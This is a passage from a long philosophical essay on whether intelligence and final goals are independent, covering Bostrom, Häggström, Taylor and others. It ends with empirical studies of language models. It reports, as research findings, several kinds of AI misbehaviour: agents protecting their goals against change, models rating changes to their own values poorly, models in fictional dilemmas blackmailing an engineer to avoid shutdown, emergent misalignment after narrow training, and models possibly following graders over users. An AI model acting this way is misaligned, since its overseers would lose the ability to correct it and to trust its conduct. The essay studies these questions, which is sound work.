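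A moral realist could reply that a machine that prefers paperclips to people hasn't discovered the moral facts, and so isn't intelligent enough. But the realist then has to say what the machine is bad at, because a mind with that preference needn't make worse predictions, even about what the best moral philosophers would conclude.

Hume's followers deny that a belief can motivate an agent without a desire. One contributor to the forum discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* thinks that when people reason about ethics, they weigh their existing desires against each other, and that this can't create a desire from nothing. Many of those desires come from social instincts. If someone told you it was ethical to buy bananas and paint them purple, you would want to know why. On this view, an AI that had no social instincts and wanted only paperclips would have no other desire to weigh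 against that one.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith looks for another way to show that final ends can be mistaken. He rejects the answer he gave thirty years earlier in *The Moral Problem* and suggests that a better one may lie in the nature of agency. If being an agent committed one to certain ends, a paperclip maximiser would be committed to them too. But it might just be a defective agent by that standard, which would not stop it from dismantling a hospital.

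### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different objection. On their reconstruction, the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think both premises are true if read charitably, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

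Predictions of superintelligence are about what Müller and Cannon call *general intelligence*. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so presumably a superintelligence could do this too, and better. The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, is about *instrumental intelligence*, or skill in reaching whatever goal one has.

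Could the argument use instrumental intelligence throughout? Müller and Cannon point out that the game-playing program AlphaZero is already superhuman at chess and threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take that world into account. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has imagined a chess computer that does so and calculates that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity.

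Müller and Cannon reply that a machine that can widen its view this far should be able to widen it further. In their example, people who fear a vastly improved Go program suppose it could think that a bribe to its opponent would win the game, and that it should rob a bank to fund it, but could never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit is arbitrary. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and general intelligence to a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

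The line is less arbitrary than they suggest. The program is already searching for ways to win, and robbing a bank is one of them. Whether some things matter more than winning is a different question. The same distinction applies to the general. The battle was a proximate end, and she gave it up because she still wanted to win the war. She might also ask whether the war was just, but people usually want many things besides victory.

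Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that would rescue the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so an AI could not discover a better one by reflecting. The other is that an AI could see that its goal was wrong and still have no motivation to change it. They think that both assumptions need a defence, and that people who warn about AI haven't stated the first one explicitly or justified it. Dung in effect defends the second. Müller and Cannon accept that a capable but unreflective system could still do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

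### Reflecting without changing

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, since people can. He is unsure how often it would do so, but he expects that it would hardly ever change its goal as a result.

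Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for "better", and because it is still a paperclip maximiser, it judges each goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it. Keeping its current goal would nearly always result in more.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't overcome its interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that if it did, making paperclips had never been its final goal, which must instead have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do.

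Häggström also asks what it would mean for the Go program to realise that killing all humans has "negative utility". If it means that killing them would lose it games, the program may correctly judge the claim to be false, and an intelligent agent should be less likely than a stupid one to accept a falsehood. If it means that killing them would break the Ten Commandments, or would leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering, the program can easily see that the claim is true, but this is irrelevant to its goal of winning at Go.

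People seem to revise their final goals after thinking about them, so one might expect machines to do the same. Häggström suggests that we are flexible partly because we don't know clearly what our final goals are, if we have any, and so try out different ones. Dung replies that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers have other goals that they pursue for their own sake. His better answer is that humans and AI systems are very different, so what is true of our goals may not be true of theirs.

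Häggström admits that his reply to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of what his opponents deny. They would be right if there were moral facts, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and if learning them compelled it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true but can't rule it out, and he thinks the possibility should lower our estimate of the danger from AI without reducing it to zero. For example, someone who would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, but who sees a one in five chance that any superintelligence would become moral and harmless, should put the risk at 0.8 × 10% = 8%.

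An agent that abandoned a bad goal for a better one might be no safer for us, because even a perfectly moral AI could do us harm. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure and minimising pain. An AI that acted on this might convert all the matter it could reach, including our bodies, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggests a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe goes to this project and people keep the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that view.

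### Why an agent would protect its goal

Häggström's paperclip maximiser shows goal-content integrity, the tendency to preserve one's final goals, because changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips. If it makes 1,000 paperclips a day and will run for another 100 days, it will produce 100,000 by keeping its goal, but only 1,000 if it changes its goal after one day. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues more generally that an agent fixated on maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it can predict would alter that function.

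Bostrom considers this motive even more fundamental than self-preservation. A program that can copy itself or move to another computer has little reason to care what happens to any one copy, as long as something with the same goals carries on. Bostrom lists four kinds of exception:

- **Signalling.** If others can see an agent's goals, it may change them to win their trust.
- **Other people's preferences.** Others may care what the agent's goals are, and it may change them to please or frustrate those people. The villain with the scanner is an extreme case.
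- **Goals about goals.** An agent may want to become the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- **Storage costs.** Part of a utility function may take up a lot of memory and be very unlikely ever to affect a decision, in which case the agent may delete it.

An agent could drop a bad goal *because* it was bad only if it already cared about having good goals. People may often be in this position. In Bostrom's example, someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Perhaps they already want to be a person who loves somebody in that way.

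An agent's motive to protect a goal is also weaker when it has several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may help an agent achieve one of its final goals without helping it achieve the whole set, so we can't predict what it will do until we know what else it wants and how much. The same applies to goal preservation. A machine that wanted paperclips slightly and its owner's approval very much might gladly give up the first goal if its owner hated paperclips.

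Still, the tendency to preserve a goal doesn't seem to depend on the goal being peculiar. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, whose basic desires we know nothing about. He finds that even if those desires were picked at random, instrumental rationality would favour choices that preserve them.

### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires any agent to preserve its goals. (Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying alive and acquiring resources.) The paper accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but claims that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

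One of their examples is Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she thinks about this goal and abandons it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake, and she declines. She never fails to do what the goal requires while she has it, because nobody offers her cake on Monday and by Tuesday eating cake is no longer her goal.

An obvious objection is that she acted irrationally on Monday, because she still had the goal when she decided to abandon it and could see that doing so would mean less cake. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to give up means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure can then occur only after the agent has dropped the goal.

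Readers of the forum LessWrong pursued the objection in a thread also titled *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, after the paper. One critic uses the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic argues that Southan and colleagues have confused failing to *achieve* a goal with failing to *take the means* to it. Marian doesn't fail to achieve her goal until the second day, but she fails to take the means on the first, when she still has the goal and knows that pressing the button is necessary for it.

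The critic seems to be right about Marian. Southan and colleagues' reason for their exception would also excuse too much. Suppose a novelist wants above all to finish her book, and knowingly drinks a poison that will kill her before she can. She will have no goals once she is dead, so she will never fail at a goal she still has. Yet drinking the poison is plainly a bad way to pursue her goal.

The wide-scope requirement allows Ronya to drop her goal outright, just as it allows a smoker to decide not to quit after all. But Marian violates it if, on the first day, she still intends to have a blue wall, believes that this depends on pressing the button, and doesn't intend to press it. The timing argument works for agents that drop a goal, but not for agents that keep one today while allowing themselves to lose it tomorrow.

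Those who expect an AI to protect its goals usually have expected utility theory in mind, which is more demanding. It tells the agent to choose whatever scores best on its present utility function, and dropping a goal is one of the things it can choose. Several readers argued that the dispute therefore depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Suppose it will make 10 paperclips today whatever it decides. If it keeps its goal, it will make another 10 tomorrow, and if it switches to wanting cakes, it will make 6 cakes instead. Counting one point for each thing it wants, the scores are:

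| How the agent scores the future | Keeps its goal | Switches to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| By today's goal, on both days | 20 | 10 |
| By whichever goal it has on each day | 20 | 16 |
| By today's goal, today only | 10 | 10 |

An agent that judges both today and tomorrow by today's goal will keep that goal. An agent that judges each day by the goal it has that day also does better to keep wanting paperclips than to switch to cakes, but it would do better still to adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy, such as wanting there to be pebbles. Only an agent that ignores tomorrow is indifferent between paperclips and cakes, and such an agent would be bad at projects that take more than a day.

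Southan replied that the argument isn't about short-sighted agents or any particular utility function, and that it doesn't predict what an AI will do. An agent might judge the future by its present goal and still treat that goal's failure as irrelevant once it has dropped the goal. This would make Ronya indifferent between keeping her goal and dropping it, since her aim is never to turn down cake and later refusals wouldn't count. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't be indifferent, because even if it counts only the paperclips it makes while it still wants them, it gets 20 by keeping its goal and 10 by switching.

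Another reader thought the real disagreement was about what a goal is. If someone tells her boss that her goal is to finish a report, but doesn't care whether she finishes it, one may doubt that she has the goal. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and thinks an AI might have such ends without the attachment that people have to theirs. He also accepts that AI systems might in practice be built to want their present values to prevail in the future. He disputes the claim that instrumental rationality *alone* would make any superintelligence preserve its goals.

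He may be partly right that an agent can drop its goal without being irrational, but this is no reason to expect that a superintelligence will give up a bad goal. The same argument also applies to good goals. If an AI could abandon the goal of making paperclips without making a mistake, another AI could abandon the goal of human welfare in the same way.

### Goals that refer to something undiscovered

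Sometimes an agent can stop doing harm without changing its final goal. An eighteenth-century doctor whose final end is his patients' health might bleed them when they have a fever, and stop when he learns that bleeding weakens them. He may also learn more about what health is. If he thought a ruddy complexion was part of being healthy, and then discovered that it was often a sign of illness, he would stop trying to produce it. He would be pursuing something different from before, but his final end would still be health.

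*A testable approach to AI value alignment* makes a similar claim about AI. Some goals describe properties of the world whose details we have yet to discover. The orthogonality thesis allows an AI to have any final goal, but this doesn't mean a rational AI could believe anything it liked about what its goal describes. An AI that pursued human well-being but assumed that well-being consisted of smiling would be making a factual mistake, which a competent agent would want to correct.

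An agent can act better by investigating what its goal refers to, and this doesn't depend on moral beliefs being motivating. But it works only if the agent has the right sort of goal to begin with. If an AI's final goal were smiles, it would be making no mistake by producing them. It might know that its designers had hoped for well-being, but this would matter to it only if it wanted what they had hoped for. A paperclip maximiser can also investigate what its goal refers to, and might conclude that plastic clips count, but it won't conclude that paperclips are human happiness.

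There also has to be a fact for the agent to discover. Philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or something else. If there is a correct answer, an intelligent agent may find it, though the people who gave it the goal may not like the answer. If there isn't, the agent will have several candidates and no way to learn through research which to pursue. An agent whose final goal was to do whatever is morally right would face the same difficulty. It would already be motivated to act on any moral facts it discovered, but if there were none, its goal would be impossible to achieve.

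An agent may find that the thing it wanted doesn't exist. Bostrom notes that an agent whose picture of the world changes may have to translate its goal into the new picture. Early chemists thought heat was a fluid, which they called caloric. A machine built to collect as much caloric as possible would eventually learn that there is no such fluid, only the motion of particles. It could then try to produce as much of that motion as possible or conclude that its goal was hopeless, and the original goal might not determine which.

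## Do goals and intelligence stay separate in minds that evolve or are trained?

A machine that sets out to collect caloric has to rethink its goal once it learns enough physics to know that caloric doesn't exist. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis believe that growing more intelligent often changes an agent's goals in this way. They accept that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, but they think it would be harder to make than some other intelligent agents, and that intelligence and goals are related in the minds that evolution and training produce.

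### Goals at a slant

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that intelligence and goals are "oblique", meaning that greater intelligence tends to change what an agent wants but doesn't lead every agent to want the same thing. Taylor rejects the "diagonal" view, which comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, that the final goals of all agents converge as the agents become more intelligent. Taylor also rejects the opposite view, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis on Arbital, which holds that a goal adds no difficulty beyond the computing needed to pursue it.

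In one argument, Taylor uses decision theory to show that how orderly an agent's goals are depends partly on how intelligent it is. In a complicated world, finding the option with the highest expected utility takes far more computation than a weak agent can manage, so its preferences will usually violate the theory's axioms. If money-pump arguments are right, a very intelligent agent will probably come closer to satisfying them. This is a fair point against the strong form, but it concerns only the structure of goals, since Parfit's stable hedonist satisfies every axiom and a paperclip maximiser could too.

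Taylor also argues from changes in an agent's picture of the world. An agent has to describe its goal in terms of things it believes exist, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general way to carry a goal over from an old picture to a new one. Wanting paperclips seems natural at about the human level of intelligence and less natural far above it. This may make some goals awkward for some minds, but the goals needn't change, just as a physicist who knows that a table is mostly empty space can still want a table.

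People who think hard about ethics often change their values. In Taylor's examples, those who have thought more about the questions are more likely to accept that enough trivial harms could outweigh one person's torture, or that a perfect computer copy of a person would be conscious. Taylor expects a superintelligence to take such revisions further. But people usually revise one value because it conflicts with another, and an agent that wanted only paperclips would have fewer such conflicts.

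The most surprising of these arguments is that nobody can fully separate an agent's goals from its beliefs by watching what it does. Suppose two women are each choosing between a museum, which they enjoy only if it rains, and a beach, which they enjoy only if it stays dry:

| | Chance of rain | Value of museum if wet | Value of beach if dry | Expected value of museum | Expected value of beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
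| Anna | 1/3 | 30 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Beth | 2/3 | 15 | 24 | 10 | 8 |

Both go to the museum, although they disagree about the weather and about how much they would enjoy each outing. In general, if we double the probability of one state relative to the others and halve the value of everything that happens in it, the agent's choices stay the same. Since beliefs depend on intelligence, Taylor doubts that goals can be independent of it.

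But the women's choices are ambiguous only to an outsider. We could ask each of them for a weather forecast. Likewise, an engineer could store a machine's forecasts and goals in different files, which would keep them separate whatever its behaviour revealed. Taylor replies that simple designs of this kind tend to break down when given enough computing power. If part of the machine searches through many possible programs, it may find one that pursues its own aims and takes over the rest of the machine.

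Taylor uses logical induction, a method of giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, as a model of how goals might change. It runs a betting market among computer programs, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, so their probabilities could end up almost anywhere. These probabilities still tend to shift as the market develops, because they have to fit with the others. Taylor suggests that an intelligent agent's goals may similarly change over time, with no predetermined endpoint. The analogy shows that goals could behave this way but not that they must, since an agent that cared about its present goal would have a reason to protect it from such revisions.

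Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, but admits to not knowing quite what the number measures. Even so small an angle wouldn't make advanced AI safe. Wei Dai commented on the essay that if superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those values match ours, then which superintelligences we build matters as much as ever.

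### Would competition weed out pointless goals?

The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor and sides with Land. Its author accepts that weird minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't make an agent kind, but disputes that a paperclip maximiser is a likely outcome when agents improve themselves and compete for a long time. The argument is mostly against the claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated.

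Nearly any agent can use resources, security and greater intelligence as means to its ends. Land thinks competition turns these means into final ends, because agents that want them for their own sake do better than agents that don't. Land ranks intelligence highest among them because it improves every other means.

A paperclip maximiser would be at a disadvantage in such a competition, according to the essay. It would have to keep its concept of a paperclip intact as its scientific understanding changed, and reject improvements to its own mind that threatened its goal, while its rivals pursued power and intelligence directly. The author accepts the usual reply that it could also pursue them in order to make paperclips, but doubts that this arrangement would last.

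A small disadvantage matters more the more often agents compete. In a single contest, like Christiano's race between two projects, it hardly matters. But if paperclip maximisers start as half of a population and leave 1% fewer successors than their rivals in each round, they make up less than 1% of it after 500 rounds.

The argument therefore needs many rounds of competition, and there might be only one. An AI with a pointless goal could win early and prevent anyone from competing with it again. The author calls this the crux, and answers that permanent rule would be a very hard intellectual problem, since the winner would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. That may be true, but an agent can solve hard problems in order to make paperclips, and once it has no rivals, nothing penalizes it for having the wrong motive.

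Competition might not favour intelligence either. One reader replied that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings so well, and that swarms of simple programs might beat more intelligent ones by copying themselves with few resources and adopting each other's tricks. The author answered that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This is true of ants, but it doesn't address programs that adapt much faster.

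The essay also appeals to human history. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and they ended up mapping the oldest light in the universe. This suggests that intelligence can broaden a goal. But the essay's other examples include monasteries, birth control and people who ruin their lives over chess, which are hard to see as steps towards greater intelligence. Human goals seem to have spread in many directions.

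Thorstad (2026) gives a reason for this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. For Land to be right, competition would have to eliminate such scruples, but humans, at least, still have many of them.

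### Values as a guide to what matters

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen, describes how evolution joins values to intelligence. An animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out before any poison can kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such a mechanism a "vicarious selector", because it rejects harmful behavior that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. Evolution added many more, from pain to social norms. These selectors also determine what the animal notices, since eyes and ears evolved to pick out food and danger. Values and knowledge of the world therefore developed together in evolved minds.

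Heylighen thinks that any intelligence needs something similar because of the frame problem: an agent can't examine everything that might happen and then apply its goal to the results. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible games. A paperclip maximiser that tried to list every obstacle to its factory would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and would never finish. Heylighen argues that people avoid this by using their many values to judge what is relevant, and that a machine with a single utility function couldn't do the same.

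This comes closer than Taylor's or Land's arguments to denying the possibility claim, at least for minds with limited computing power. But an agent can have a sense of relevance without humane values or even several final ends. By playing against itself, AlphaZero learned to focus on promising chess moves instead of examining every possible game, and the only thing that made a move promising was that it tended to lead to a win. A paperclip maximiser could learn in the same way what tends to matter for making paperclips.

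Heylighen also says that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns to predict how human texts continue, so it picks up facts and values from the same texts. Developers then train it further to give helpful answers. Heylighen argues that a model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production would never propose using human flesh as raw material, because that would be a wildly implausible continuation.

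Thorstad tried something similar with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. So a model can understand that an instruction has unstated limits. But a paperclip maximiser that understood people well could give the same answer, and a model's reply to a question is weak evidence of how it would act if it had a laboratory.

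### Agents without goals

*After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient in February 2026, argues that rational people don't have goals, in the sense of final outcomes at which they direct their actions, and that rational AIs shouldn't either. Taylor, Land and Bostrom all take such goals for granted. On the essay's account, rational people take part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A mathematician tries to do excellent mathematics, which tends to lead to more excellent mathematics. Her proof is part of the practice the way a note is part of a melody. This is close to Sylvan's view that much of what philosophers call taking means is really doing part of an activity.

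The essay sums up the attitude as "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about honesty in this way wants more of it but won't lie to get it. A scientist who only wanted as many people as possible to believe the truth might use fraud or bribery whenever that seemed likely to work.

The essay also proposes that the agent choose actions by adding two scores. The first measures the action's own honesty, and the second, which has a smaller maximum, measures how honest the agent expects its future actions to be. Suppose the maximums are 10 and 3. A lie scores 0 for its own honesty, so its total can't exceed 3, even if it guarantees a lifetime of honesty afterwards. A plain truth totals 10 if it has no effect on future honesty. The agent would instead choose a slightly evasive answer worth 9 if it added 2 to the future score, for a total of 11.

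The essay concedes in a note that one can still describe the honest agent as maximising expected utility, though its utility function will look unnatural. The agent therefore still has a place on Bostrom's graph of intelligence and goals. The essay also allows that agents who simply maximise some outcome may be a natural type. It disputes the stronger versions of the thesis, arguing that some ways of valuing things survive training and selection better than others. For example, when an honest act spreads honesty, that success reinforces the habit of acting honestly. If a government uses a secret police to promote democracy, however, the police may grow powerful and take over.

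That may explain why some values last, but bad ones can last in the same way. In a vendetta, each killing provokes the next and teaches the children how to take revenge, so the families promote vengeance by practising it. The Gradient's *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Virtue* asks whether an AI mathematician might count stripping the Earth for computing power as part of doing mathematics. Its answer depends on virtues such as kindness and honesty governing everything the AI does, and somebody would have to instil those virtues. One reader commented that this imposes human standards on machines from outside, although the essay warns against imposing outside standards on a practice.

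### What experiments on language models can settle

Language models let researchers check some of these claims, but they can't rule out a highly intelligent machine with a pointless final goal. One example would prove that such a machine is possible, but no number of sensible machines would prove that it isn't, because they would all come from a small part of the range of possible minds. Today's language models have similar designs, learn from overlapping collections of human text, and come from companies that want to sell a useful product, so a mind built in another way might be quite different.

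Trained models are much better evidence about whether intelligence and goals are correlated, since they are among the intelligent systems that exist. But a pattern among them may result from how companies train them and disappear if the training changes. Researchers also see mostly what a model does or says, and the same behaviour can serve a final end or a proximate one.

### Consistent preferences, inconsistent mistakes

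In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models have preferences orderly enough for a utility function to represent. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked repeatedly and swapped the order of the outcomes, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

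The answers varied, so they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and estimated these numbers from the choices. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then:

> P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

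More capable models fitted this formula better. They also had fewer circular preferences like the job candidate's. Choosing at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Their preferences between lotteries also came closer to matching expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

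These results fit Taylor's point that preferences become more orderly with intelligence. The content of the preferences was also correlated with capability, since models that did better on a broad test of knowledge had more similar preferences. This is evidence against the no-correlation claim for this group of models. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data caused the similarity, in which case intelligence may have had little effect on it.

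Some of the shared preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. From GPT-4o's choices, the researchers calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations outside the training. So the models' abilities didn't tie them to one set of preferences.

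The larger models also gave low ratings to descriptions of futures in which their preferences, especially strong ones, had been changed. This looks like goal-content integrity, and it counts slightly against the selection essay, whose author said that the protection of inherited goals would weaken the argument. But the models were only rating descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

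Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether failing models pursue the wrong thing consistently or just behave erratically. Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question thirty times. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, the error is all bias. If its wrong answers keep changing, much of the error is variance. They split the total as follows:

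> Error = Bias² + Variance

Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error, so a model can become more incoherent in this sense while making fewer mistakes. If a small model has an error of 0.50, of which 0.10 is variance, its incoherence is 20%. A larger model with an error of 0.12, of which 0.06 is variance, is much better at the task, but its incoherence is 50%.

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Errors were still more incoherent when a model reasoned for longer than usual, although those attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

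Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

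Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue a wrong goal. But they measured bias against a known correct answer, and they believe the training in their tests rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that bias will come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. Their results therefore offer little reassurance about a capable model that has learned a bad goal.

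The two studies are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues looked at long chains of reasoning and action. An agent with orderly preferences may still be unable to carry out a long plan, and its erratic mistakes don't show that it lacks a stable goal. Ahab could want the whale just as much every day and still steer a different wrong course each time he was lost in fog. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

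### How training spreads goals

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that teaching a model one narrow skill can make its conduct worse elsewhere, which suggests that its skills and values are not fully separate. They took a model already trained to be safe and trained it further on code with security flaws. It then sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary remarks unrelated to programming, such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by training models on risky financial advice and bad advice about car maintenance.

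In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how far the effect spreads. They trained models on narrow sets of examples, asked them up to 1,414 general questions, 50 or 100 times each, and had other models score the answers for harmlessness. The better a model had learned the narrow examples, the worse it usually behaved elsewhere. When the examples were bad financial advice, changing the training schedule didn't produce a model that learned them equally well but stayed clearly safer in general.

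Training a model on real answers to chemistry questions that internet readers had downvoted most made its general behaviour worse. Training it on the answers they had rated highest also made its behaviour worse, but by less. Some of the damage may therefore come from the model losing the effects of its earlier safety training, rather than from its acquiring anything like a malicious goal.

The harm varied by question, with average scores ranging from 73 to 99 (higher scores mean less harm). Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of this variation from the model's internal activity when it read each question before the narrow training. So how the bad conduct spread depended partly on how the model already represented the world, much as we would expect from Taylor's view.

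These findings raise a problem for Heylighen's claim that language models give ethical answers by default. The claim may hold for a model trained on ordinary human writing, but further training on one subject can make harmful answers much more likely. The model's knowledge and values are connected, as Heylighen says, but training can spread bad values through this connection as easily as good ones.

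Good conduct can spread as well. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested ways to prevent this. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar situations lowered its blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%.

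A set of examples in which people faced ethical dilemmas and the AI advised them worked about as well as a set that closely imitated the test. The first set had only 3 million tokens (pieces of words), while the second had 85 million.

The model had apparently learned something more general than how to pass one test. But the developers had chosen which reasoning to teach, and equally careful training in bad reasons might have generalized too, so the result doesn't clearly support the moral realist's hope that reasoning leads a mind to morality.

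A model may also learn to please whoever grades its work. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that cares about its users and one that cares about its score could behave identically. To tell them apart, researchers could take versions of a model from different stages of training, teach each that its grader wants one thing and its users another, and see which it does.

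If the later versions sided with the grader more often, that would be evidence that training a model to perform better can also change whose wishes it follows. It wouldn't show that the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake, since it might follow the grader as a means to something else or merely out of habit. The same doubt applies to the models that stopped blackmailing engineers, which may have come to care about the reasons they learned or may just have learned which answers score well.
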